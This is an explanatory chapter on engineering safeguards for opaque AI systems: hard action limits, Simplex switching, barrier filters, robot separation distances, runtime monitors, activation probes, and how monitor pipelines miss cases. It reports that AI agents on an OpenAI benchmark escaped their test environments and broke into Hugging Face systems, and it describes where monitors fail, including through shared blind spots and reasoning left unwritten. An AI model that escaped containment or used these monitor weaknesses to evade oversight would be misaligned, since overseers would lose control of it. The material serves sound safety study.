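Engineers can restrict a system to a list of permitted actions. The program that passes a warehouse robot's commands to its motors might accept "go to shelf", "lift", "lower" and "stop", and discard everything else. A customer service model might be able to draft a refund but lack the password needed to send money. Withholding the password is safer than telling the model not to send money, because a model can fail to follow an instruction. A permitted action can still be dangerous at the wrong moment, such as lowering a pallet when someone is under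 it.

Caps on speed and force reduce the harm from such mistakes. Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*, report that the current standard sets "reduced speed" at no more than 250 millimeters per second and lists force and pressure limits for 29 regions of the body. *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) describes how engineers turn a force limit into a speed limit. They treat the body part as a spring and cap the energy that a collision can put into it:

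v = F ÷ √(k × m)

Here v is the highest permitted speed, F is the force limit, k is the stiffness of the body part, and m combines the moving masses of the robot and the person. With illustrative values of 150 newtons for the force limit, 25,000 newtons per meter for the stiffness and 8 kilograms for the combined mass, the highest permitted speed is about 0.34 meters per second.

This cap works even if the robot never detects the person, which makes it one of the most dependable limits, but it is far less useful if the robot is holding a knife.

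### A simple controller that can take over

Fixed caps apply all the time, even when nobody is near. The *Simplex* arrangement instead leaves a model in control until its commands become dangerous. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) explains that engineers first proposed it for testing new controllers on safety-critical machines. It has three parts:

- An *unverified controller* performs well but comes with no guarantee. This can be a neural network, and *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) notes that it can also be a human pilot.
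- A *verified controller* is simple enough for engineers to prove what it will do. It may only be able to brake.
- A *decision module* applies a switching rule that determines which of the two controls the machine.

The rule depends on which states are *recoverable*. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines these as the states from which the verified controller can keep the machine safe from then on, given the machine's inertia.

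Suppose a delivery robot must not cross a line at the edge of a road. Its top speed is 2 meters per second, and its brakes slow it by 2 meters per second every second, so it needs 1 meter to stop from top speed. The decision module checks the robot every 0.1 seconds, in which time it can travel up to 0.2 meters. At top speed, the robot must therefore be at least 1.2 meters from the line for the model to stay in control. Each check goes as follows:

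1. The model proposes a command, such as "full speed ahead".
2. The decision module measures the robot's speed and its distance from the line.
3. If the robot could still stop in time after another 0.1 seconds of the worst possible command, the module lets the model's command through.
4. Otherwise the verified controller brakes.

If the robot is 1.25 meters from the line, the module lets the command through. At the next check the robot is 1.05 meters away, so the verified controller takes over and stops it 5 centimeters before the line. It does so even if the model misread a reflection or learned a strange rule in training. The proof covers only the braking and the switching rule, which are far smaller than the model and much easier to verify.

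Working out which states are recoverable is the difficult part. If engineers are unsure how strong the brakes are and assume half the strength, the calculated stopping distance doubles to 2 meters and the verified controller takes over much earlier than necessary. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) identifies this as the main constraint on a switching rule that is safe without being too cautious. One remedy is to use several fallback controllers instead of one.

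Another difficulty is deciding when to return control to the neural network. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) write in *Neural Simplex Architecture* that the verified controller traditionally keeps control permanently once it has taken over. Their version can return control to the network, and retrains it after it proposes an unsafe action. They tried it on a ground rover and on an artificial pancreas, which doses insulin.

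A fallback controller that only brakes is easy to verify in advance, but one that steers a group of aircraft may not be. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) proves that checks made during operation can replace advance verification of the fallback. In one of its case studies, neural networks controlling groups of F-16 aircraft occasionally gave unsafe commands, but the architecture still prevented collisions.

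### Changing a command as little as possible

A *control barrier function* allows a gentler kind of intervention, in which a filter adjusts the model's command only as much as safety requires. At every step, it solves a small optimization problem:

choose u to minimize |u − u_model|², subject to ḣ(x, u) ≥ −α × h(x)

- x is the current state, such as the positions of a robot and an obstacle.
- h(x) is the barrier function. It is positive in safe states, zero at the boundary and negative in unsafe states.
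- u_model is the model's command, and u is the command that the motors receive.
- ḣ(x, u) is the rate at which h changes if the motors carry out u.
- α is a positive number that sets how quickly h may shrink. (The general theory also allows more complicated functions of h.)

The condition allows h to fall quickly when h is large, but the permitted rate of fall shrinks to zero as h approaches zero. At the boundary, where h is zero, it cannot fall at all, so a machine that starts in a safe state stays in one.

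Suppose the delivery robot has to stay at least 0.2 meters from the line. Then h is its distance from the line minus 0.2, and ḣ is the negative of its speed towards the line. The condition becomes a speed limit of α × (distance − 0.2). With α = 1, the limit is 2 meters per second at a distance of 2.2 meters, 1 meter per second at 1.2 meters, and zero at 0.2 meters. If the model's commanded speed is below the limit, the filter doesn't change it.

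This guarantee holds only if the robot can brake hard enough. A robot that follows the limit exactly must decelerate at α times its speed. With α = 1 and a speed of 2 meters per second, the required braking is the most this robot can manage. With α = 2, the robot could approach faster, but without brakes twice as strong, it could cross the boundary.

### Tests on learned robot controllers

Three research groups have tried barrier filters on the same robot model, π0.5, without retraining it. π0.5 is a *vision-language-action model*, which turns camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. *VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduced a simulated test in which an arm does household tasks with obstacles placed in its way. *Your Model Already Knows* (Park, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) and *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal, 2026) extended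 the test to moving obstacles.

| Test | Collisions, no filter | Collisions, filter | Task success, no filter | Task success, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues, still obstacles | 82.9% | 31.1% | 57.8% | 67.5% |
| Park and colleagues, moving obstacles | 76.3% | 26.9% | 69.4% | 69.1% |
| Agarwal, mostly moving obstacles | 65.6% | 27.3% | 62.9% | 61.4% |

The filters cut collisions by more than half in all three tests, while average task success fell little or not at all. In the first test, success rose, partly because an arm that knocks something over often can't finish its task.

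Success fell more on long tasks than on average. In the longest group, it fell from 63.5% to 45.5% in the test by Park and colleagues, and from 54.3% to 46.3% in the one by Hu and colleagues. This is probably partly because a detour can take the arm into positions that were rare in the model's training data, where the model behaves erratically.

Agarwal also tested a physical arm. With the filter, it touched the obstacle in 3 of 16 runs, down from 11 without it, and completed 11 of the tasks, down from 13. The obstacles in these tests were objects such as bottles and boxes, so the results are only indirect evidence about protecting people.

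A collision rate of about 30% is consistent with the mathematical proof by Hu and colleagues, because the proof assumes that the filter has identified the right obstacle and drawn a shape that fully encloses it. The proof also covers only the arm's gripper, so the rest of the arm can still hit things.

Agarwal extended the protection to the wrist and forearm and measured the benefit of better perception. In one group of runs with a moving obstacle, the collision rate fell from 46.0% without the filter to 22.4% with it. Giving the filter the obstacle's exact shape and motion, which no real robot has, reduced the rate only to 18.4%, so most of the remaining collisions in those runs had other causes. Two possible causes are that the filter doesn't cover the elbow and upper arm and that it doesn't predict the obstacle's movement between updates. Agarwal reports a measured reduction in collisions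 and doesn't claim a guarantee.

### How far away a worker must be

Factories often protect people with a simpler rule: the robot must be able to stop before a person can reach it. The minimum gap is called the *protective separation distance*. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) sets out the usual formula, which in slightly condensed form is:

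S = v_h × (T_r + T_s) + v_r × T_r + B + Z

- v_h is the person's speed towards the robot, and v_r is the robot's speed towards the person.
- T_r is the reaction time, from the moment the person comes too close until the brakes engage.
- T_s is the stopping time, from then until the robot is still.
- B is the distance the robot covers while braking.
- Z is an allowance for measurement errors and for how far a hand can reach into the sensor's field before the sensor detects it.

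Suppose a person walks towards a robot arm at 1.6 meters per second while the arm moves towards them at 1.0 meters per second. The reaction time is 0.1 seconds, the stopping time is 0.3 seconds, the braking distance is 0.15 meters and the allowance is 0.2 meters.

| Part of the distance | Calculation | Meters |
|---|---|---|
| Person walking until the robot has stopped | 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.3) | 0.64 |
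| Robot moving before it brakes | 1.0 × 0.1 | 0.10 |
| Robot braking | given | 0.15 |
| Allowance | given | 0.20 |
| Total | | 1.09 |

The robot must start to stop when the person is still 1.09 meters away, or about 3 feet 7 inches.

The formula comes from ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2 incorporates most of that document and covers separation distance in Annex L, which is normative, meaning that anyone who claims to meet the standard has to follow it. Hartmann and colleagues compared the old and new texts and report that the separation formulas moved into this annex. The calculation above therefore follows the current standard's method, but an engineer designing a real workplace should take the exact terms from Annex L.

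Slowing the robot shortens the required distance. With the same brakes, an arm moving at 0.25 meters per second needs only about 0.51 meters. A robot can therefore keep working as someone approaches if it slows in time. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes a common arrangement in which a laser scanner monitors two zones around the robot. The robot slows steadily as a person crosses the outer zone and stops if the person enters the inner one.

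The distance depends heavily on the assumptions. Every extra 0.1 seconds of reaction time adds 0.26 meters to it in this example. With a reaction time of 0.2 seconds and an allowance of 0.4 meters, the distance would grow from 1.09 to 1.55 meters.

The required distance between person and robot depends just as much on the assumed speed of the person. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* used 0.8 meters per second because the workspace was small, which gave a distance of 0.35 meters. At 1.6 meters per second, the same robot would need about 0.53 meters. When nobody measures the person's speed, the 2016 specification uses 1.6 meters per second, or 2.0 if the person is within half a meter, according to Bricher and Müller (2025) in *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods*.

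### Guards that depend on learned perception

A laser scanner is dependable because it measures distances without having to recognize objects, but it can't tell a passing cart from a person. Bricher and Müller used neural networks to locate people and their body parts in camera images, so that a robot would slow down only as much as each situation required. This cut the time per work cycle by up to 15%. They stress that their system is a feasibility study, not a certified safety device.

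A guard like this can be opaque in the same way as the model it limits. It may fail to detect a worker in an unusual posture, and its developers may be unable to explain why. The rule that stops the robot is still correct, but it receives the wrong distance.

The barrier filters have the same weakness. Agarwal used one AI model to name the hazard and another to find it in the image. In 6 of 624 runs, a plausible but wrong name led the filter to protect a different object. A filter's information can also become outdated. When Park and colleagues located the obstacle only at the start and then let it move, the arm collided in 70.8% of runs, only slightly fewer than the 76.3% with no filter.

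Their own filter updates the obstacles continuously, but it has to exclude the object the arm is supposed to pick up. It identifies that object by reading part of π0.5's internal attention. This works well in their tests, but it makes the filter partly dependent on the model. If the model goes for the wrong object, the filter may stop protecting that object.

Some researchers train the safety filter itself. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) found that such filters reduced collisions, but worked more reliably when given the exact positions of obstacles than when inferring them from images. With images, collision rates stayed high on two of the tasks.

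The safest design probably combines these guards, with learned perception making small adjustments within limits that don't depend on it. A camera system could slow a robot early and smoothly, a laser scanner could stop it at a fixed distance, and a force cap could limit the damage if both fail.

### When stopping is dangerous

The *fallback state* is the condition a system goes into when it must stop its task. For an arm bolted to the floor, this can mean standing still. The three filters that researchers tested on robots respond very differently when no safe command exists. The filter by Park and colleagues makes an emergency stop. The filter in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (Parma, Tonola and colleagues, 2026) brakes as hard as the motors allow. Agarwal's filter carries out the model's original command and records the event, so it offers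 no protection in this situation, which is the most dangerous one.

For other machines, stopping can cause an injury. A humanoid robot that loses power falls over, possibly onto the person the stop was meant to protect. It has to keep balancing while it stops, and the controller that balances it may itself be a neural network. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) points out that the stopping time depends on this controller and on where the robot is in its stride. Engineers can measure the worst-case stopping time and use it to calculate a separation distance, but they can't certify the result as they can for a fixed arm. If a humanoid needs one second to stop, a person walking toward it at 1.6 meters per second covers 1.6 meters in that time, not counting the robot's own steps.

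A car that stops in a freeway lane obstructs the traffic behind it. Pulling over is often safer, but it was the wrong choice for the Cruise car with a woman trapped underneath. An aircraft can't stop in midair, so the Auto GCAS system, which keeps aircraft from flying into the ground, rolls the plane and pulls it up, according to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*.

A fallback needs its own analysis for each situation where the system might use it. A car might stay put after hitting a person, move to the shoulder after a sensor fault, and slow down gradually in fog. The car has to rely on its perception again to choose between these, which is a reason to keep the operating domain narrow. For example, a shuttle that never exceeds walking pace on a private road can stop almost anywhere.

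### What tight limits cost

Every limit also blocks some harmless actions. Parma and colleagues ran simulations in which a robot arm repeated a pick-and-place task for 15,000 seconds near a person whose movements they had recorded. With standard speed limiting, which assumes that the person keeps approaching at a constant speed, the arm completed the task 41 times. With a barrier filter that predicted the smallest gap between arm and person during braking and let the arm swerve, it completed the task 994 times.

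Much of that gain came with a new risk, because an arm that swerves away from a person may hit something else or confuse the person. Parma and colleagues therefore tested another version that slows the arm and limits its swerving. This version reduced the average deviation from the planned path by 63%.

People at work have a strong incentive to bypass a guard that makes a machine nearly useless, so such a guard may not stay in use for long. Uber had turned off the factory-fitted emergency braking in its test cars before the crash in Tempe. Hartmann and colleagues note that the 2025 robot standard adds guidance on preventing workers from bypassing safeguards. Reducing unnecessary stops is therefore partly a safety measure.

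### Advice that people act on

Speed limits and separation distances don't help with a model that gives advice, because the harm doesn't come from the model moving anything. A chatbot can contribute to a death by telling someone with chest pain to rest. A person can reject bad advice before it causes harm, but experiments with doctors show that people often accept it. Engineers also can't write a barrier function against harmful advice, because nobody can yet define harmful advice mathematically.

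Designers can restrict a model's answers without understanding how it chooses among them. Suppose a model helps to sort emergency calls. Its designers could limit it to three outputs: send an ambulance immediately, send the next free ambulance, or pass the call to a human dispatcher. Experts can then consider in advance what would happen if each answer were wrong, which is impossible for a model that can write anything.

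The list leaves out "no ambulance needed" because a mistake there could be fatal, so only a person can make that decision. Fixed rules can add more protection. For example, if the caller says that someone isn't breathing, ordinary code sends an ambulance immediately, whatever the model outputs. The model can make a response more urgent than the fixed rules require, but never less.

Even under this restriction, a model that wrongly marks 12 routine calls as urgent during one shift ties up ambulances that other people may need. Passing too many calls to the dispatcher also takes up time that other callers may need, and a tired dispatcher may start to approve whatever the model suggests.

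Numerical limits suit some medical advice. Suppose a hospital caps a painkiller for children at 15 milligrams per kilogram of body weight. For a child who weighs 20 kilograms, the software blocks any dose above 300 milligrams, including a recommendation of 3,000 caused by a misplaced decimal point. But if someone enters the child's weight as 200 kilograms, the cap rises to 3,000 milligrams and the software allows that dose. A dose within the cap can also be wrong because the child is allergic to the drug or needs surgery instead.

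Such limits work only if the model can't add its own text. A caller told "the next free ambulance is coming, but this is probably indigestion" might hang up, even though the first half of the message was on the permitted list. For the most dangerous decisions, people should write the messages in advance and let the model only choose between them. The aircraft networks that score five possible pieces of advice already work this way. They can't give any other advice, but they can still choose the wrong one of the five, and "clear of conflict" could be deadly at the wrong moment.

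## Automatic monitors and what they miss

Limits on action still leave room for harm, so engineers also add *runtime monitors*, which check a system during use and can raise an alarm, hand over control or stop the system. Most monitors turn what they observe into a score and raise an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more failures but also produces more false alarms, so describing a monitor requires both its *detection rate*, the share of real failures that set it off, and its *false-alarm rate*, the share of harmless cases that do.

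### Unfamiliar situations

Neural networks are more likely to fail on inputs unlike their training data, so some monitors look for such inputs. Simple versions check whether a single camera image looks unusual. Huang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling*, point out that some failures show up only in how one image follows from another. They built a monitor for robot arms that learn surgical tasks by imitating human operators:

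1. A neural network learns to turn random noise into a prediction of what the camera will see four steps later (about 0.4 seconds on the physical robot), given the recent images and the commands sent to the arm. It learns only from successful demonstrations.
2. In use, the monitor runs this network backwards, starting from the image that actually arrived. A normal image turns back into ordinary noise, while an abnormal one turns into noise far from the average.
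3. The score is the squared distance from that average.

The threshold also comes from successful runs, so engineers don't have to collect failures first. Suppose they record the highest score in each of 19 successful runs and set the threshold at the highest of the 19. If the next successful run is like the others, each of the 20 runs is equally likely to contain the highest score, so the chance of a false alarm is 1 in 20. This method is called *conformal prediction*. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) describes using the highest score of a whole run as simple but conservative. A harmless spike in one of the 19 runs can raise the threshold throughout every later run, which makes failures easier to miss.

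Huang and colleagues tested their monitor on four tasks, two simulated and two on a physical robot, with 20 kinds of failure. With the camera on the robot's wrist, the main version detected 95.6% of failures and raised false alarms in 2.5% of successful runs. Four versions that started training from different random numbers averaged 93.4% and 4.7%. The researchers caused 230 of the 320 failures on purpose, for example by moving objects or freezing the camera image, so the mix of failures may differ from the mix in a hospital.

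The 5% guarantee holds only while new runs resemble the calibration runs. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) lists reasons they may stop doing so, including worn hardware, drifting sensors and operators who change their habits. The false alarm rate can far exceed its target. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) set its thresholds to flag about 10% of successful runs, but one of the methods it compared flagged about 60% on real robots.

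Such monitors can't detect when the model handles a familiar situation badly. The toy braking network fails to brake at closeness 0.4 and full speed, and it might do so even if its training data contained many such cases. A surgical robot that smoothly performs a familiar movement on the wrong piece of tissue could also look normal. These monitors can also raise false alarms, because many unfamiliar situations are harmless.

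### Text and proposed actions

A second model can monitor a language model by reading the user's request, the reply, or a command that the language model proposes to run. If the monitor produces a score, developers usually choose a threshold that flags only a small share of harmless conversations. The monitor may instead answer only "harmful" or "harmless", which leaves developers no threshold to adjust.

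Anthropic uses a variant in which the model checks its own conversations. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Claude receives a short instruction after each reply to judge whether the conversation is potentially harmful, what kind of harm it involves and how urgently a person should look at it. This takes little extra computation because the model has already processed the conversation. With Claude Fable 5, the method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labelled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

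These percentages measure agreement with a stronger classifier. If both classifiers miss the same harmful conversation, it isn't counted, so the actual detection rate could be lower. The actual false-alarm rate could also be lower, because some of the "false" alarms may have flagged real harm that the stronger classifier missed.

A monitor that checks only a model's actions misses the reasoning behind them, and the reasoning a model writes out can omit what drove its answer. *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, a UK AI Security Institute report based partly on 25 expert interviews, found that experts disagree about whether monitoring actions, combined with safeguards such as blocking or undoing them, will be enough to prevent harm. A monitor that reads the text is also likely to miss errors that take specialist knowledge to recognize, such as a dose that is wrong for this patient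 but would be right for another.

### Activations

Monitors can also be probes, the small classifiers trained on a model's activations. The simplest kind multiplies each activation by a weight, adds a constant, and squeezes the total into a score between 0 and 1:

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(w₁ × a₁ + w₂ × a₂ + … + b))

With activations of 0.9 and 0.2, weights of 4 and −2, and a constant of −1.5, the total is 1.7 and the score is about 0.85. If the threshold is 0.8, the monitor raises an alarm. The weights come from training on examples that someone has labeled harmful or harmless, so the developers don't need to know what either activation stands for.

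In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) built a more elaborate probe for Beam, a language model from their employer, Reflection AI. The probe has about 350,000 parameters and updates a running memory at every token, so its score also reflects earlier parts of the conversation. They set the threshold to flag at most 5% of a set of harmless but difficult conversations. The probe then detected 93.1% of harmful passages, while a monitor that used Kimi K3 to read the text detected 72.7%.

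The comparison favors the probe in some ways. Its developers trained it on over a million labeled passages. The labels came from a language model, which labeled a passage only if every route through its list of questions led to the same verdict, so the figures provide little evidence about the most ambiguous cases.

Google DeepMind has deployed probes in Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe the research behind these probes in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. They chose the threshold that minimized a weighted average of error rates, with a weight of 50 for false alarms on ordinary requests, 5 for missed attacks, and 2 for false alarms on legitimate security questions. Attacks are very rare, so even a small false-alarm rate on ordinary requests would affect far more people than the attacks do.

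| Error | Simple probe | Improved probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms on ordinary short requests | 1.05% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| False alarms on legitimate security questions | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Missed harmful requests, short prompts | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Missed harmful requests, very long prompts | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |

Both probes in the table were trained only on short prompts. The simple one averages its score over the whole prompt, and it missed nearly every harmful request in prompts of up to a million tokens. Its miss rate on short prompts was 13.7%, so testing it only on those would not have revealed the problem. The improved probe uses the highest score in any stretch of ten tokens.

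A probe may also miss an error that leaves no trace in the activations. This could happen when a model gives the wrong dose because it learned the wrong dose. Even when a probe finds information in the activations, the model may not be using it, and Barez and colleagues advise caution in interpreting its presence.

### Handing over when unsure

A monitor can estimate how uncertain the model is and hand over difficult cases, instead of looking for a particular kind of harm. A common way to estimate uncertainty is to train several models and see whether they agree. Suppose engineers train five versions of the braking network from different random starting numbers. In one situation their scores are 0.7, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.9, so all five would brake. In another the scores are 0.6, 0.4, 0.2, −0.3 and −0.5, so three would brake and two would not. The vehicle should then slow down and hand over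 control. Engineers can use successful runs to set the threshold for disagreement, as they do for unfamiliar images.

All five networks can also agree and be wrong. If their shared training data contained too few fast vehicles at middle distances, all five may confidently fail to brake for one. Huang and colleagues point out that a robot monitor that checks only the commands a model chooses may miss a problem with the camera or an arm that doesn't move as commanded, which can happen with cable-driven surgical instruments. Their own monitor detected more failures than the command-based ones they tried.

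A handover between two programs is much quicker than one to a person, who may need several seconds to understand the situation. Kramár and colleagues used their improved probe for the clear cases and passed the unclear ones to Gemini 2.5 Flash. On short prompts, each alone caught 91.4% of harmful requests, and the probe wrongly flagged 0.7% of ordinary requests, compared with 0.3% for Flash. Passing about 8% of requests to Flash gave a lower weighted error than using either alone, at roughly a fiftieth of the cost of sending everything to Flash. The margins of error are wide, so the saving is more certain than the gain in accuracy. This arrangement can't correct the probe's confident mistakes, because only requests with middling scores go to Flash.

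People who want help with harmful tasks also try to evade all these monitors, so detection rates from tests may overstate how much the monitors catch in deployment.

### Ten thousand false alarms

A monitor with good detection and false-alarm rates can still produce alarms that are almost all false. Suppose one output in 100,000 is dangerous, and a monitor detects 95% of dangerous outputs and raises false alarms on 1% of harmless ones. In a million outputs, it would catch 9 or 10 of the roughly 10 dangerous ones and raise about 10,000 false alarms. If a person spends one minute on each alarm, the review takes about 167 hours, or more than four working weeks.

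The share of alarms that are real follows from *Bayes' rule*:

share real = (r × d) ÷ (r × d + (1 − r) × f)

Here r is the share of outputs that are dangerous, d is the detection rate and f is the false-alarm rate. Only about 0.095% of alarms are real, or one in roughly 1,050. On a test set in which half the examples are dangerous, however, 99% of the same monitor's alarms would be real.

Even a monitor that caught all 10 dangerous outputs would leave people with the same 10,000 false alarms to review. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.01% would leave only about 100, which a person could review in under two hours. Experiments on automation bias and approval fatigue suggest that a reviewer who sees a thousand false alarms for every real one is also likely to start dismissing alarms.

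### What a second check adds

Developers can send every alarm to a second monitor and ask a person to look only if that monitor also flags the output. Suppose a probe checks every output, and a language model with the same detection and false-alarm rates reviews the ones the probe flags. If the two make their mistakes independently, the reviewing model clears 99% of the false alarms but also wrongly clears 5% of the real ones. However, they may make some of the same mistakes. For example, both might flag a harmless lesson because it uses the vocabulary of computer security. The last column of the table assumes that the reviewing model repeats half of the probe's false alarms.

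| Per million outputs | Probe alone | Second check, independent errors | Second check, half the false alarms shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous outputs caught | 9.5 | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| False alarms | 10,000 | 100 | 5,000 |
| Review time | 167 hours | 1.8 hours | 83 hours |

This arrangement cannot catch a dangerous output that the probe misses, because the reviewing model never receives it. To catch more, developers can run both monitors on every output and raise an alarm if either one flags it. If their errors were independent, both would miss only 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of dangerous outputs. One would get through per 40 million outputs, compared with one per 2 million for the probe alone. False alarms would nearly double, to about 19,900 per million outputs.

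If the reviewing model misses exactly the same dangerous outputs as the probe, one per 2 million still gets through, and the reviewing model only adds false alarms. Partial overlap also makes it much less effective. If the reviewing model can never catch a fifth of the dangerous outputs that the probe misses, and catches 95% of the rest, about one per 8 million gets through. That is about five times as many as we would expect if the two monitors' misses were independent.

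Monitors often have components, knowledge or training data in common with the systems they check or with each other, which could cause them to fail on the same inputs. In the surgical tests, the robot's controller and its monitor processed camera images with the same pretrained network, so if that network can't tell two materials apart, the monitor probably can't either. When Claude assesses its own conversation, a gap in its knowledge can affect both the reply and the assessment. Two monitors from different companies may still have learned from similar text or from labels that similar models wrote.

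Two monitors with the same miss rate may miss the same cases or different ones. The improved probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash each missed 8.6% of harmful requests in short prompts. Using both would catch all of these requests if the two monitors missed entirely different ones, and none if they missed the same ones. Developers can find out by running both monitors on the same known failures and counting how many get past both. They can also choose monitors that depend on different signals, such as a camera and a force sensor on a robot's wrist, because the force sensor still works when glare obscures the camera's view.

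### Before, during or after the action

An alarm prevents harm only if it leads to a response before the harm becomes irreversible:

time to raise the alarm + time to respond < time until nobody can undo the harm

In a replay of recorded runs, the surgical monitor raised its alarm an average of 0.98 seconds after a failure began. Suppose an instrument starts to drift towards a blood vessel 15 millimeters away at 10 millimeters per second, and the arm needs 0.2 seconds to stop after the alarm. The instrument travels about 12 millimeters and stops about 3 millimeters short of the vessel. At 20 millimeters per second, it reaches the vessel after 0.75 seconds, before the alarm. Both cases would count as successes in the monitor's detection rate.

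Blocking an action until the monitor has approved it avoids this race. It suits irreversible actions, such as sending money, deleting records or giving a drug. Alfano and colleagues note that a text monitor can inspect a reply before the user receives it, or a command before it runs, but frequent checks add cost and delay. If each check takes two seconds, an agent that performs 500 actions spends about 17 minutes waiting. A false alarm also stops a legitimate action, so a false-alarm rate of 1% would block about five of the 500. A moving robot usually can't wait for approval, so it needs limits that act within a fraction of a second.

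Interrupting an action once it has begun slows the system less, since the monitor can work in parallel with the model. The Beam probe scores each token as the model produces it, and running it on one extra processor slowed a system with 64 simultaneous users by only 0.6%. It can sometimes raise an alarm while the model is still reasoning about a harmful command, before the model issues it. But the 93.1% figure counts an alarm anywhere in a harmful passage, including after the command. Alfano and colleagues also replayed attacks by testers from the security company Gray Swan and estimated that the probe would cut the attacks' success rate from 8.27% to 0.56%. That estimate treats an attack as blocked if the alarm came by the end of the reply. This is right if the system withholds the reply until it is complete, but a user who sees the text word by word may already have read the harmful part.

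Reviewing a system's actions afterwards can prevent the next harmful one, but it can't undo those already finished. Anthropic's self-assessment runs after each reply, and Zhang and colleagues report that since June 2026 it has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had not identified. Such review is useful when harm builds up over many conversations, but it comes too late to stop a single fatal piece of advice.

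On a long task, an alarm can come late and still leave time to act. In July 2026, AI agents running a cybersecurity benchmark at OpenAI escaped their closed test environments and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *Unread, Not Unreadable*, a blog post about the incident, Henry (2026) quotes OpenAI's conclusion that its monitor of written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach if it had been running. Because the monitor was switched off, the breach is not evidence that it would have missed anything. OpenAI was judging its own product in hindsight, and someone would still have had to answer the alert and stop the agents, but a day is far more time than most alarms allow.

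### Monitors that companies rely on now

By late 2026, the leading developers were combining several kinds of monitor. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system for monitoring the company's internal use of its models. It begins with activation probes, followed by a model that reviews activity, an investigating agent, an automated investigation and finally a human response. This order suits a low base rate of misbehavior, because a check that takes little compute can cover everything and leave those that need more compute or human time for the few cases that look suspicious. But if the later stages examine only what the probes flag, they can't catch anything the probes miss.

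Anthropic runs production monitors built on tools that translate activations into text, but Lindsey wrote on December 3, 2026, that they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defense. The need for them is growing because Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

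Reading activations may also create a privacy problem. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that their translations of activations could reveal traits the model had inferred about a user from context, such as gender or occupation. A safety monitor built this way could expose these inferences even when neither the user nor the model had stated them.

Nobody can easily check how much a production monitor misses, because missed cases are rare among the outputs it doesn't flag. IT Brief UK reported that OpenAI acknowledged in March 2026 that it could not yet confidently measure the share of problems its monitoring missed in open-ended real use. In the earlier example, where one output in 100,000 is dangerous and the monitor catches 95% of those, about one in two million unflagged outputs is dangerous. An auditor who spent a minute on each unflagged output would need, on average, about 33,000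 hours, or 16 working years, to find one dangerous case.

OpenAI now also tests its monitors on recorded incidents and simulated attacks. These tests give a much faster estimate, but only for the kinds of failure that somebody has already seen or imagined. AISI's *Technical primer*, published on December 2, 2026, describes many monitoring techniques as new, with limits that researchers still understand poorly.

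## Arguments and rules on using systems that cannot be fully explained

Developers can limit, supervise and monitor a system whose outputs they can't explain, but somebody still has to decide whether to use it at all. In 2018 a UK House of Lords committee said that nobody should deploy an AI system that could substantially affect a person's life unless the system can give a "full and satisfactory explanation" of its decisions. If "full" means complete and exact, the theorem by Suzuki and Wang suggests that no large language model could meet this condition with an explanation short enough to read. Most of the debate is about less extreme positions.

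### Use a model that people can read

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks that post-hoc explanations are the wrong remedy when a decision is serious. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019) argues roughly as follows:

1. A post-hoc explanation must differ from the model somewhere. If it matched everywhere, it would be a readable model with the same outputs, and nobody would need the original.
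2. An explanation that matches the model in 90% of cases is wrong in one case out of ten, and the reader can't tell which.
3. For many serious decisions, a readable model is about as accurate as an opaque one.
4. People should therefore use the readable model.

Rudin's best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will offend again. It draws on a questionnaire with more than 100 items, and its developer keeps the formula secret. Rudin's alternative predicts a new arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offenses, and anyone with more than three prior offenses. On data from one Florida county, it was about as accurate as COMPAS. A defendant can check these rules quickly, notice if the court has the wrong age on file, or object to the use of age.

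Rudin's argument depends most on its third step, which is well supported for tables of meaningful facts, such as ages and prior offenses. The support is weaker for photographs and text, where a single pixel or letter means little by itself. Rudin and others have built readable image classifiers that perform nearly as well as ordinary ones, but nobody has a readable substitute for a frontier language model. A court or a lender can therefore get clear guidance from the argument, while a company with a chatbot learns only that it should keep the chatbot away from serious decisions.

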